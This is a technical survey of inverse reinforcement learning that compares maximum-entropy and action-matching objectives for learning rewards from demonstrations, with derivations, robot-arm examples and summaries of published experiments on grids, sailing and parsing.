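# Maximum-entropy and action-matching objectives for learning rewards from demonstrations

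## Learning a reward from demonstrations: the inner and outer loops

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an expert's recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this rule and searches for behaviour with a high total score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three early algorithms for IRL. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving to explain why IRL is useful. A driver balances several aims at once, and most drivers can demonstrate the trade-offs even though they are hard to write down exactly.

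Most IRL algorithms alternate between two steps. An inner loop trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the current guess at the reward, and an outer loop adjusts that guess to fit the expert better. Two competing objectives for measuring this fit have been in use since about 2007. The maximum-entropy objective, the more common of the two, selects the reward under which the expert's whole trajectories are most probable. Action matching selects the reward whose trained policy most closely repeats the expert's individual actions. The two objectives are identical under certain conditions, so any difference between them in an experiment must come from a condition that didn't hold.

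### A robot arm as the running example

Suppose a robot arm has to move its hand to a goal on a table. The state $s$ consists of the joint angles, the joint speeds and the position of the goal. The action $a$ is the set of torques the motors apply during one short time step. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$. A natural reward $r(s,a)$ is minus the distance between the hand and the goal. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 of an immediate one. Together these form a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions.

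A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that it can expect from a given state onwards, and its Q-function is the same quantity when the first action is fixed in advance:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

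An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its value function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, and any action that maximizes $Q^*(s,a)$ is optimal in state $s$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the equation also works as an algorithm, because repeatedly applying its right-hand side to any initial guess at the values produces estimates that converge to $V^*$.

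A demonstration is one recorded run of the expert, $\tau = (s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$. It contains states and actions but no rewards. For the arm, a person might produce one by steering the joints by hand. The set of all demonstrations is $\mathcal{D}$.

### Why not simply copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning is an alternative to IRL that takes less computation. It fits a policy by supervised learning, using each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. It needs no reward, simulator or inner loop.

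The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is that the policy's own mistakes change the states it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this can make the loss grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if the cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each of $T$ steps is at most 1, then its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. The bound is tight in that the extra loss does grow quadratically on some problems.

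Suppose the arm's task takes 50 steps and the policy has a 1% chance of error at each step when it is in states the expert visits. If every error costs one bad step and the arm then recovers, the expected number of bad steps is 0.5. With the same error rate, if the first error knocks the hand into a region that no demonstration covers and every later step is bad too, the expected number is $\sum_{t=1}^{50}(1-0.99^t)$, or about 11.

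So the damage from a mistake depends heavily on whether the learner can recover. DAgger, a later algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the training set and refits. Ross and colleagues prove that if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly in $T$. This guarantee does not hold in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that cloning a deterministic expert from $N$ demonstrations of $H$ steps, in a problem with $|S|$ states, achieves a shortfall of order $|S|H^2/N$, and that in the worst case even being able to query the expert does not improve on this. The two results are compatible because the worst case includes problems where recovery from a mistake is impossible.

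The problem is worse for the arm because its torques are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert can suffer an error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data, even in systems where the effect of any small push dies away exponentially fast. The proof uses two systems. Each has its own expert who keeps it stable, but either expert's policy would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations are too few to reveal which system the learner is in. A learner that imitates well on the data will therefore destabilise one of them. In the paper's simulation, a policy fitted by squared error drifted further and further from the expert's path and did worse over the full run than applying no control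 at all. Policies that commit to several actions at a time reduced the drift, as did diffusion models (generative models that can represent complicated distributions over actions). In theory, sufficiently spread-out demonstrations also help.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists freedom from compounding errors as the first benefit of IRL over direct imitation. The inner loop trains the policy by reinforcement learning on states that the policy itself reaches, so the arm practices recovering from its errors. But the lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues prove covers every method that learns from expert data alone, and they explicitly include IRL without further interaction. IRL therefore has this advantage only if it has access to the environment, or knowledge of its dynamics, and a reward that still makes sense off the expert's path.

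The other argument for learning a reward is that it can carry over to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. A learned reward might instead capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere on the map. Similarly, if the learned reward for the arm really is something like closeness to the goal, one can move the goal and train a new policy without new demonstrations. A reward can also be reused for an arm with different joints, where the policy that was best for the expert's arm may perform poorly.

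### The two-level problem and its trivial solution

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the reward, for instance the weights of a neural network that takes in a state and an action and outputs $r_\theta(s,a)$. In the form that Szot and colleagues use, with the symbols changed slightly, IRL is then a bilevel problem, one optimisation with another inside it as a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta,\pi_\theta) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \pi_\theta \in \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

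The loss $L$ on the left is the outer objective, and the maximisation on the right is the inner loop. Following the formula exactly takes a lot of computation, because each small change to $\theta$ requires solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem before the next change. Many practical algorithms therefore run the inner loop for only a few steps at a time, even though the policy then lags behind the reward.

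The problem is also ill-posed, which is a worse difficulty than the computation it requires. If $r_\theta(s,a) = 0$ everywhere, every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal, including one that moves the arm at random and one that copies the demonstrations exactly. If the solver may choose whichever optimal policy gives the lowest outer loss, it can pair the zero reward with the cloned policy and get a perfect action-matching score without learning anything about the task. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed choosing, among the rewards that make the expert optimal, one that separates the expert's policy from other policies as sharply as possible.

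The zero reward is easy to spot and reject, but less extreme cases are harder. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two rewards can agree with all the recorded behaviour and still lead to different actions in states that no demonstration reached. For example, data from one corner of the table may not be enough to distinguish a reward for getting close to the goal from a reward for following a particular curve.

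### Soft-optimal policies

One remedy changes the inner loop so that each reward produces exactly one policy. It requires two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a policy in a state, written $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, is the average value of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ when the policy itself picks the action $a$. It measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. It is zero when one action has probability 1, and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when there are two equally likely actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how poorly a distribution $q$ approximates $p$. It is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value.

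The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy at each step, where the temperature $\alpha > 0$ sets how much randomness is worth. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give its equations, known as the soft Bellman equations. For a finite set of actions they read:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big], \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

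$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(a \mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)\big)/\alpha\Big).$$

For continuous torques, an integral replaces the sum. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the log-sum-exp becomes an ordinary maximum, which gives the usual Bellman equation.

A short calculation shows where the log-sum-exp comes from. Hold the soft values of the next states fixed, take any policy $\pi$ in state $s$, and substitute the formula for $\pi_{\text{soft}}$ into the divergence:

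$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + \alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = V_{\text{soft}}(s) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{soft}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The left side is the policy's objective. The divergence is never negative, so the maximum is $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$, and only $\pi_{\text{soft}}$ reaches it. This uniqueness is one reason why Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, put an entropy term in their inner loop. It also rules out the zero reward. Under that reward, the soft-optimal policy maximises only entropy, so with four actions available in every state it picks uniformly, and a particular ten-step sequence of actions has a probability of $4^{-10}$, about one in a million. A reward that favours the goal can make a sequence that reaches it far more likely.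 Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to every reward in runs of fixed length doesn't change the policy. Potential shaping, a broader family of changes that also preserve the optimal policy, matters a good deal for transfer.

The entropy term also models the expert's mistakes. Gleave and Toyer interpret it as assuming that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rarer than mild ones, so a poor demonstration is improbable but never impossible. Real experts' mistakes may be more systematic.

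The soft-optimal policy differs from the Boltzmann policy on optimal values, which solves the ordinary Bellman equation first and then picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. Suppose the arm must pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The left side offers one route to the goal and the right side offers two, each route takes two moves, and each move costs 1. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the ordinary values are $-2$ on both sides, so the Boltzmann policy goes right half the time. The soft value of going right is $-2 + \log 2$, because the arm can still choose between two routes after that move, so the soft-optimal policy goes right two times in three. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that, in general, the Boltzmann policy spreads its choices only at the current step, while the soft-optimal policy also heads for states where it will have choices later.

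### Two outer objectives and three tests

Write $R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ for the total reward of a trajectory. The two outer losses are then:

$$\text{Maximum entropy:}\qquad L_{\text{ME}}(\theta) = \log Z(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[R_\theta(\tau)\big], \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau \exp R_\theta(\tau)$$

$$\text{Action matching:}\qquad L_{\text{AM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2\big] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

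The maximum-entropy line is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations when each trajectory has probability $\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z(\theta)$. The partition function $Z(\theta)$ sums over every trajectory the arm could take. This formula assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes; random outcomes require causal entropy, which is introduced with the derivation. In the action-matching line, $\pi_\theta(s)$ inside the squared error is the single action that the policy outputs. The likelihood version is, up to a constant that does not depend on $\theta$, the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ over the expert's states, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy.

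The maximum-entropy loss contains no policy, so a method can raise the reward along the demonstrations directly. It needs a policy only because $Z$ sums over all trajectories, which is infeasible for a real arm, so algorithms estimate $Z$ from the trajectories that the current policy produces. The action-matching loss depends on the reward only through the policy, so changing the reward requires a hypergradient, the derivative of the outer loss taken through the inner loop's solution or update. This is harder to compute, but it ties the reward to the policy that training on it produces.

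The two losses agree on the obstacle example. Each of the three routes has total reward $-2$, so maximum entropy gives each a probability of $e^{-2}/(3e^{-2}) = 1/3$. The soft-optimal policy goes right with probability $2/3$ and then chooses equally between two routes, so each of these also has probability $1/3$. The Boltzmann policy on optimal values would instead give each of these two routes probability $1/4$, and the losses would no longer match. Squared error can also break the match, because it depends only on the action the policy outputs and not on how widely the policy spreads its choices.

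The objectives can be compared on three tests. One is fidelity, which is how closely the policy trained on the learned reward reproduces the expert. Fidelity can be measured by the policy's actions or by its return under the true reward, and the two measures can disagree badly. The cloned arm above, with its 1% error rate, could match the expert's actions very closely and still earn a poor return.

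The outer loop is stable if it converges, and if it converges to a similar result when the random seed or step size changes. Zeng and colleagues identify one problem with algorithms that alternate between updating the policy and the reward. The current policy is not yet optimal for the current reward, so the outer loop corrects the reward using trajectories from the wrong policy. They address this by having the policy learn on a faster schedule than the reward.

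To test transfer, one freezes the learned reward, changes the arm's starting position, goal or dynamics, trains a new policy from scratch on that reward, and measures the policy's success at the true task. Cloning cannot be tested in the same way because it does not learn a reward.

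## Matching the expert's actions through a planner, 2007–2012

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, proposed an early form of action matching that combines cloning with IRL. Neu and Szepesvári kept the loss from cloning and applied it to the parameters of a reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s \mu_E(s)\sum_a \big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_E(a \mid s)\big)^2.$$

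Here $\mu_E(s)$ is the fraction of the expert's steps that start in state $s$, and $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ is the fraction of those visits on which the expert chose $a$. Counts over the demonstrations give estimates of both. This squared error compares probabilities, so it suits a finite set of actions, whereas the squared error for the robot arm compares torques. A state that the expert never visited adds nothing to the loss, and the policy's behaviour there depends entirely on the reward and the planner.

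### The gradient, step by step

The inner loop solves the decision problem for the current reward, using known dynamics, and returns the optimal values $Q^*_\theta$. Neu and Szepesvári used the Boltzmann policy on these values, which takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*_\theta(s,a)/\alpha)$, because its probabilities change gradually with $Q^*_\theta$. A policy that always took the best action would change only in sudden jumps as $\theta$ varied, and the loss would be flat between jumps.

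Like the soft-optimal policy, this policy picks actions uniformly at random when the reward is zero everywhere, so the zero reward fits a consistent expert badly. The scale of the reward remains a problem, because if a reward already ranks the expert's action first in every visited state, scaling it up always lowers the loss.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss needs the derivative of each action probability, which is

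$$\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta_k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k} - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,b)}{\partial\theta_k}\right).$$

An action becomes more likely if the change in $\theta_k$ raises its value by more than the average over actions. The remaining unknown is the derivative of $Q^*_\theta$. This looks difficult, because $\theta$ affects both the rewards and the optimal policy that collects them. Neu and Szepesvári prove that, for almost every $\theta$, one can hold the optimal policy fixed. The derivative, written $\varphi_k$, then solves

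$$\varphi_k(s,a) = \frac{\partial r_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_b \pi^*(b \mid s')\,\varphi_k(s',b),$$

where $\pi^*$ is any policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^*_\theta$. This is the ordinary equation for the Q-function of a fixed policy, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its derivative with respect to a weight is just that feature, and $\varphi_k(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of the feature after taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

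Suppose the arm can go left and reach the goal in two moves, passing close to an obstacle once, or go right and take four moves that all stay clear. Each move has a penalty of $\theta_1$, each close pass has a penalty of $\theta_2$, and $\gamma = \alpha = 1$. The value of going left is $-2\theta_1-\theta_2$, and the value of going right is $-4\theta_1$. When $\theta_1=\theta_2=1$, these values are $-3$ and $-4$, so the policy goes left with probability 0.73. The expert always goes right. The derivatives of the two values with respect to $\theta_2$ are $-1$ and 0, so a small increase in $\theta_2$ lowers the probability of going left by about 0.20 times the increase. A small increase in $\theta_1$ raises that probability by about 0.39 times the increase. Gradient descent therefore increases the penalty for close passes and reduces the penalty for moves.

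The phrase "almost every $\theta$" is necessary because optimal values have kinks. At the fork, the optimal value is the larger of $-2\theta_1-\theta_2$ and $-4\theta_1$. Its slope in $\theta_2$ is $-1$ when $\theta_2 < 2\theta_1$ and 0 when $\theta_2 > 2\theta_1$, but it has no single slope at $\theta_2 = 2\theta_1$, where the best route changes. Neu and Szepesvári show that if the reward changes at a bounded rate with $\theta$, the optimal values do too, with a bound at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large. A standard theorem then implies that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the factor is 100, so a small change in the reward can change the values a lot.

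Many parameter vectors also produce the same policy, and the plain gradient depends on how the reward is parameterized. If a feature is in centimetres instead of metres, its values are 100 times larger and the correct weight is 100 times smaller. The plain gradient for that weight is 100 times larger, so an update with the same step size changes the feature's contribution to the reward 10,000 times as much. To address this, Neu and Szepesvári use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy. Let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of all the action probabilities with respect to $\theta$. The update follows $(H^\top H)^\dagger\nabla J$, where the dagger denotes a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some changes to $\theta$ leave the policy unchanged. In the limit of very small steps, the policy follows the same path whatever units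 the features use.

### What happens when the feature scales are wrong

Neu and Szepesvári tested the method on a 10×10 grid where each of four moves succeeded 70% of the time. The true reward was a random weighted sum of five features, and the data were usually ten optimal trajectories of 100 steps. They ran the method with plain gradients, natural gradients and RPROP, which adapts the step size for each parameter. They compared the results with those of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm, which searches for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. The scores below are mean values of the loss $J$, measured against the expert's true policy.

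| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Mixed by a random matrix | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed by noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The mixed features could still express the true reward exactly, but the noisy ones generally could not. The comparison favours the gradient methods because $J$ is the quantity they minimise. The max-margin scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the original features. The plain gradient's results are more informative because it optimised the same objective as the natural gradient and did best on the original features, yet its error rose more than twentyfold after the mixing. A change of units doesn't in itself raise the action-matching loss, but it can still make an optimiser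 with a fixed step size perform poorly.

In feature matching, the objective itself depends on the features' units. Suppose the expert's expected totals for two features are 0 and 1, and the learner's are $-0.01$ and 1. If the true reward gives both features a weight of 1, the learner earns 99% of the expert's return. If it instead gives the first feature a weight of 1,000, the expert still earns 1 but the learner earns $-9$, although the gap between their feature totals is still 0.01. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee assumes a bound on the true weights, which in effect assumes that the right scales are roughly known.

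The second test was a sailing task, in which a boat crosses a lake while the wind shifts at random. On a 4×4 lake, the policy learned with natural gradients chose the wrong action in fewer states than the max-margin policy did. Neu and Szepesvári reported only the share of states with wrong actions, which later proved a poor guide to return on the same task. They suggested updating the policy and reward in parallel at different speeds, as Zeng and colleagues later did, to avoid solving a decision problem after every change to the reward.

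### The action likelihood in Bayesian IRL

In the same year, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same Boltzmann policy from a different starting point. They treated the expert's actions as evidence about an unknown reward $R$. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time, so that the choices are independent given the states. The likelihood of the demonstrations is then

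$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a;R)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q^*(s,b;R)/\alpha\big)}.$$

In their notation, a confidence parameter replaces $1/\alpha$. High confidence means the expert rarely picks an inferior action. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over rewards gives a posterior, a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the behaviour. The prior can express, for example, that most states have rewards near zero.

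Without the denominator, adding a constant to every reward would change the likelihood but not the policy. Ramachandran and Amir absorbed the denominators into a constant when they derived their posterior, although the denominators depend on $R$. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote them out as above. In this form, the log-likelihood is the likelihood version of action matching, with the Boltzmann policy on optimal values as $\pi_\theta$.

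Ramachandran and Amir explored the posterior with PolicyWalk, a random walk over reward vectors. At each proposed step, it checks whether the current policy is still optimal and replans only if it is not. They also proved that the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward minimises the expected loss in value under the posterior. In random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than an algorithm by Ng and Russell. The tests used two deliberately imperfect experts, one that had stopped learning early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Ramachandran and Amir left open how well the learned reward would work if the learner's dynamics differed from the expert's.

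Choi and Kim showed that the posterior mean reward can produce a policy that differs from the expert's. In their example, five states form a chain, with rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always chooses the first action. Under the posterior mean reward, however, the second action is optimal at the left end, because the mean averages over many rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. The most probable reward reproduces the expert's policy. This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns average loss over the posterior and doesn't guarantee agreement with the data.

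The likelihood is still in use. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) includes a version for road networks that computes the optimal values with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts the Boltzmann likelihood and lists the maximum-entropy trajectory model as an alternative. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the average of the action probabilities over uncertain optimal values, because this average has no known closed form.

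### Squared error against log-likelihood

With the planner and the Boltzmann policy held the same, the choice between squared error and log-likelihood becomes a choice between two ways of scoring the same probabilities. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit by rewriting the average log-likelihood as

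$$\sum_{s}\mu_E(s)\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The negative log-likelihood has the same weights $\mu_E(s)$ as the squared loss, and both are minimised by a policy equal to $\pi_E$ if the reward can produce one. They differ in how strongly they correct a mistake. Suppose a state has two actions, the expert always chooses the same one, and the learner's policy chooses it with probability $p$. With $\alpha = 1$, increasing the optimal value of the expert's action relative to the other's reduces the squared loss at a rate of $4p(1-p)^2$ and the negative log-likelihood at a rate of $1-p$. Both rates are 0.5 at $p=0.5$, but at $p=0.01$ they are about 0.04 and 0.99. The squared loss gives almost no correction when the policy is confidently wrong, so gradient descent can stall there. However, a single bizarre action by the expert can dominate the log-likelihood, whereas its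 effect on the squared loss is bounded.

Choi and Kim compared the two losses, using the same prior, on small grids of 24×24 and 32×32 cells, with 36 to 1,024 reward weights and ten trajectories of 50 steps. Each loss gave the smaller shortfall in true return in three of the six settings. Natural gradients, which had worked very well with five features, did badly here. On the 24×24 grid with 144 weights, squared-error policy matching fell short of the expert's return by 0.67 with plain gradients and by 8.97 with natural gradients. Choi and Kim suggest that the natural gradient's distance measure may be ineffective when there are many weights.

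Ratia and colleagues designed two grids with more structure. In one, the agent had to walk along a narrow passage beside a pit, and in the other it had to follow paths to a goal. They compared log-likelihood, squared error and MWAL, which matches feature expectations by updating the weights multiplicatively. With full derivatives, all three methods did well. In the narrow passage, every method earned over 0.95, and log-likelihood earned the most at 0.987, compared with the expert's 0.996. Ratia and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the other two mainly to local minima, where some learned policies fell into the pit or took a slow route out. This fits the weak correction from squared error, although they did not test that explanation.

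### How a few wrong actions can ruin a voyage

The gap was far larger in the sailing task. Ratia and colleagues gave each method 5,120 expert trajectories in each of ten runs and averaged the results. They tried three ways of computing the derivative of $Q^*$: the full fixed-point recursion, a matrix formula that holds the policy fixed, and a single step of the recursion. The expert's true return was $-11.76$.

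| Derivative | Measure | Log-likelihood | Squared error | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursion | True return | −11.76 | −1,630.48 | −15,440.31 |
| | Agreement with expert | 93.87% | 90.90% | 83.87% |
| Policy held fixed | True return | −11.76 | −2,035.15 | −395.45 |
| | Agreement with expert | 93.91% | 91.05% | 85.43% |
| One step | True return | −11.76 | −416.44 | −16,814.30 |
| | Agreement with expert | 94.53% | 93.91% | 86.29% |

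With full derivatives, a perfect return and one more than 100 times worse came from policies whose agreement differed by three percentage points. The returns differed so much because the task gives a penalty of 100,000 for sailing directly into the wind. Sailing with, across or partly against the wind has a penalty of 1 to 4 per move, and changing tack adds a delay with a penalty of 3. If moves directly into the wind explain the whole gap, and one ignores discounting, the squared-error policy made one such move about every 62 voyages, and MWAL's policy made one every six or seven. Ratia and colleagues inspected the solutions and found that a small number of moves against the wind caused most of the loss.

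Agreement counts every state equally, but a disagreement doesn't lower the return where two actions are equally good, and lowers it very little where the boat rarely goes. The log-likelihood policy differed from the expert's in about 6% of states and still matched the expert's return. Squared error with the one-step derivative and log-likelihood with the policy held fixed both had 93.91% agreement, but the return for squared error was $-416.44$. With the policy held fixed, MWAL agreed with the expert less often than squared error but had a much better return.

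These returns depend on the size of the penalty, so they don't give a general measure of how much worse squared error is. If the penalty had been 1,000 instead of 100,000, the same rate of wrong moves with full derivatives would have lowered the average return by about 16. The averages also cover only ten runs, and the squared-error results varied more than those for log-likelihood. Ratia and colleagues thought that differences between the sampled demonstrations might explain some of the changes in squared error's score from one derivative to another.

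The large changes in MWAL's results are harder to explain. Neu and Szepesvári proved that holding the optimal policy fixed gives the exact derivative almost everywhere, so the first two methods should give nearly the same answer if both use the same greedy policy. They did for log-likelihood, and the matrix formula cut the running time from 332 seconds to 53. Ratia and colleagues left MWAL's improvement from $-15{,}440$ to $-395$ for further investigation.

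They did not test maximum entropy, which they cited but set aside as a different kind of problem, so MWAL's poor returns are not evidence about how it performs. Three other studies from these years did test it. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) compared seven methods, including squared-error policy matching, on a 16×16 grid with trajectories of at most 60 steps. Their own method maximised the action likelihood, but it replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with a Boltzmann-weighted average of the action values, which removes the kinks that the maximum creates. With 30 or more trajectories, it earned the highest return of the seven. Maximum entropy lagged, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggest that it is better suited to much longer demonstrations.

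In Choi and Kim's grid experiments, squared-error policy matching with plain gradients had a smaller shortfall than maximum entropy in five of six settings, though the difference was often small. Both studies used small problems with known dynamics, where a planner can compute the optimal values directly.

In the third comparison, *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Neu and Szepesvári treated the grammatical analysis of a sentence as a series of decisions, with human-annotated sentences as the demonstrations. They noted that policy matching smooths over single actions and maximum entropy over whole trajectories, a difference that underlies the objection to action matching known as label bias. On the standard test set, policy matching removed 26% of the baseline parser's error and maximum entropy about 21%. When they repeated the comparison with ten-fold cross-validation,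 which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

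## The maximum-entropy objective, 2008–2010

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the main alternative to matching actions through a planner. They modelled the probability of each whole trajectory, whereas Neu and Szepesvári, like Ramachandran and Amir, had modelled the probability of each action. Among the distributions whose feature expectations equal the expert's, Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy.

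The requirement that a learner's expected feature totals equal the expert's comes from Abbeel and Ng. Let $f(\tau)$ be the vector of feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, and let $\tilde f$ be its average over the demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, any learner that meets this requirement earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

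Many different models can match the same totals. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and drives in circles on that one. Such a model assigns high probability to a pattern that the data give no reason to expect. The highest-entropy distribution that matches the totals spreads the interstate miles and bridges over many trips.

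### Where the exponential comes from

The unknowns are the probabilities $p(\tau)$, one for each trajectory. For now, actions have deterministic outcomes and $\gamma = 1$. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau) = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1$. With a vector of multipliers $\theta$ for the feature constraints and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the sum, the Lagrangian is

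$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to a single $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau')\big).$$

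The weights $\theta$ are Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature constraint in the original problem, which contains no reward. They act as reward weights because trajectories with a higher $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ are more probable. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities.

Substituting $p_\theta$ back into the Lagrangian leaves $\log Z(\theta) - \theta^\top\tilde f$, which is the maximum-entropy loss $L_{\text{ME}}$ for a linear reward. The gradient of this loss is the model's expected features minus the expert's, so each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

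$$\tilde f - \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)f(\tau).$$

If the expert crosses more bridges than the model does, the weight on bridges goes up. The loss's matrix of second derivatives is the covariance matrix of the features under the model, so the loss is convex and has no poor local minima. In the later paper *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues contrast this with Boltzmann policies on optimal values, where the fitting problem is not convex and the fitted policy has no performance guarantee. The convexity depends on the reward being linear in $\theta$, so the loss is not convex with a neural-network reward.

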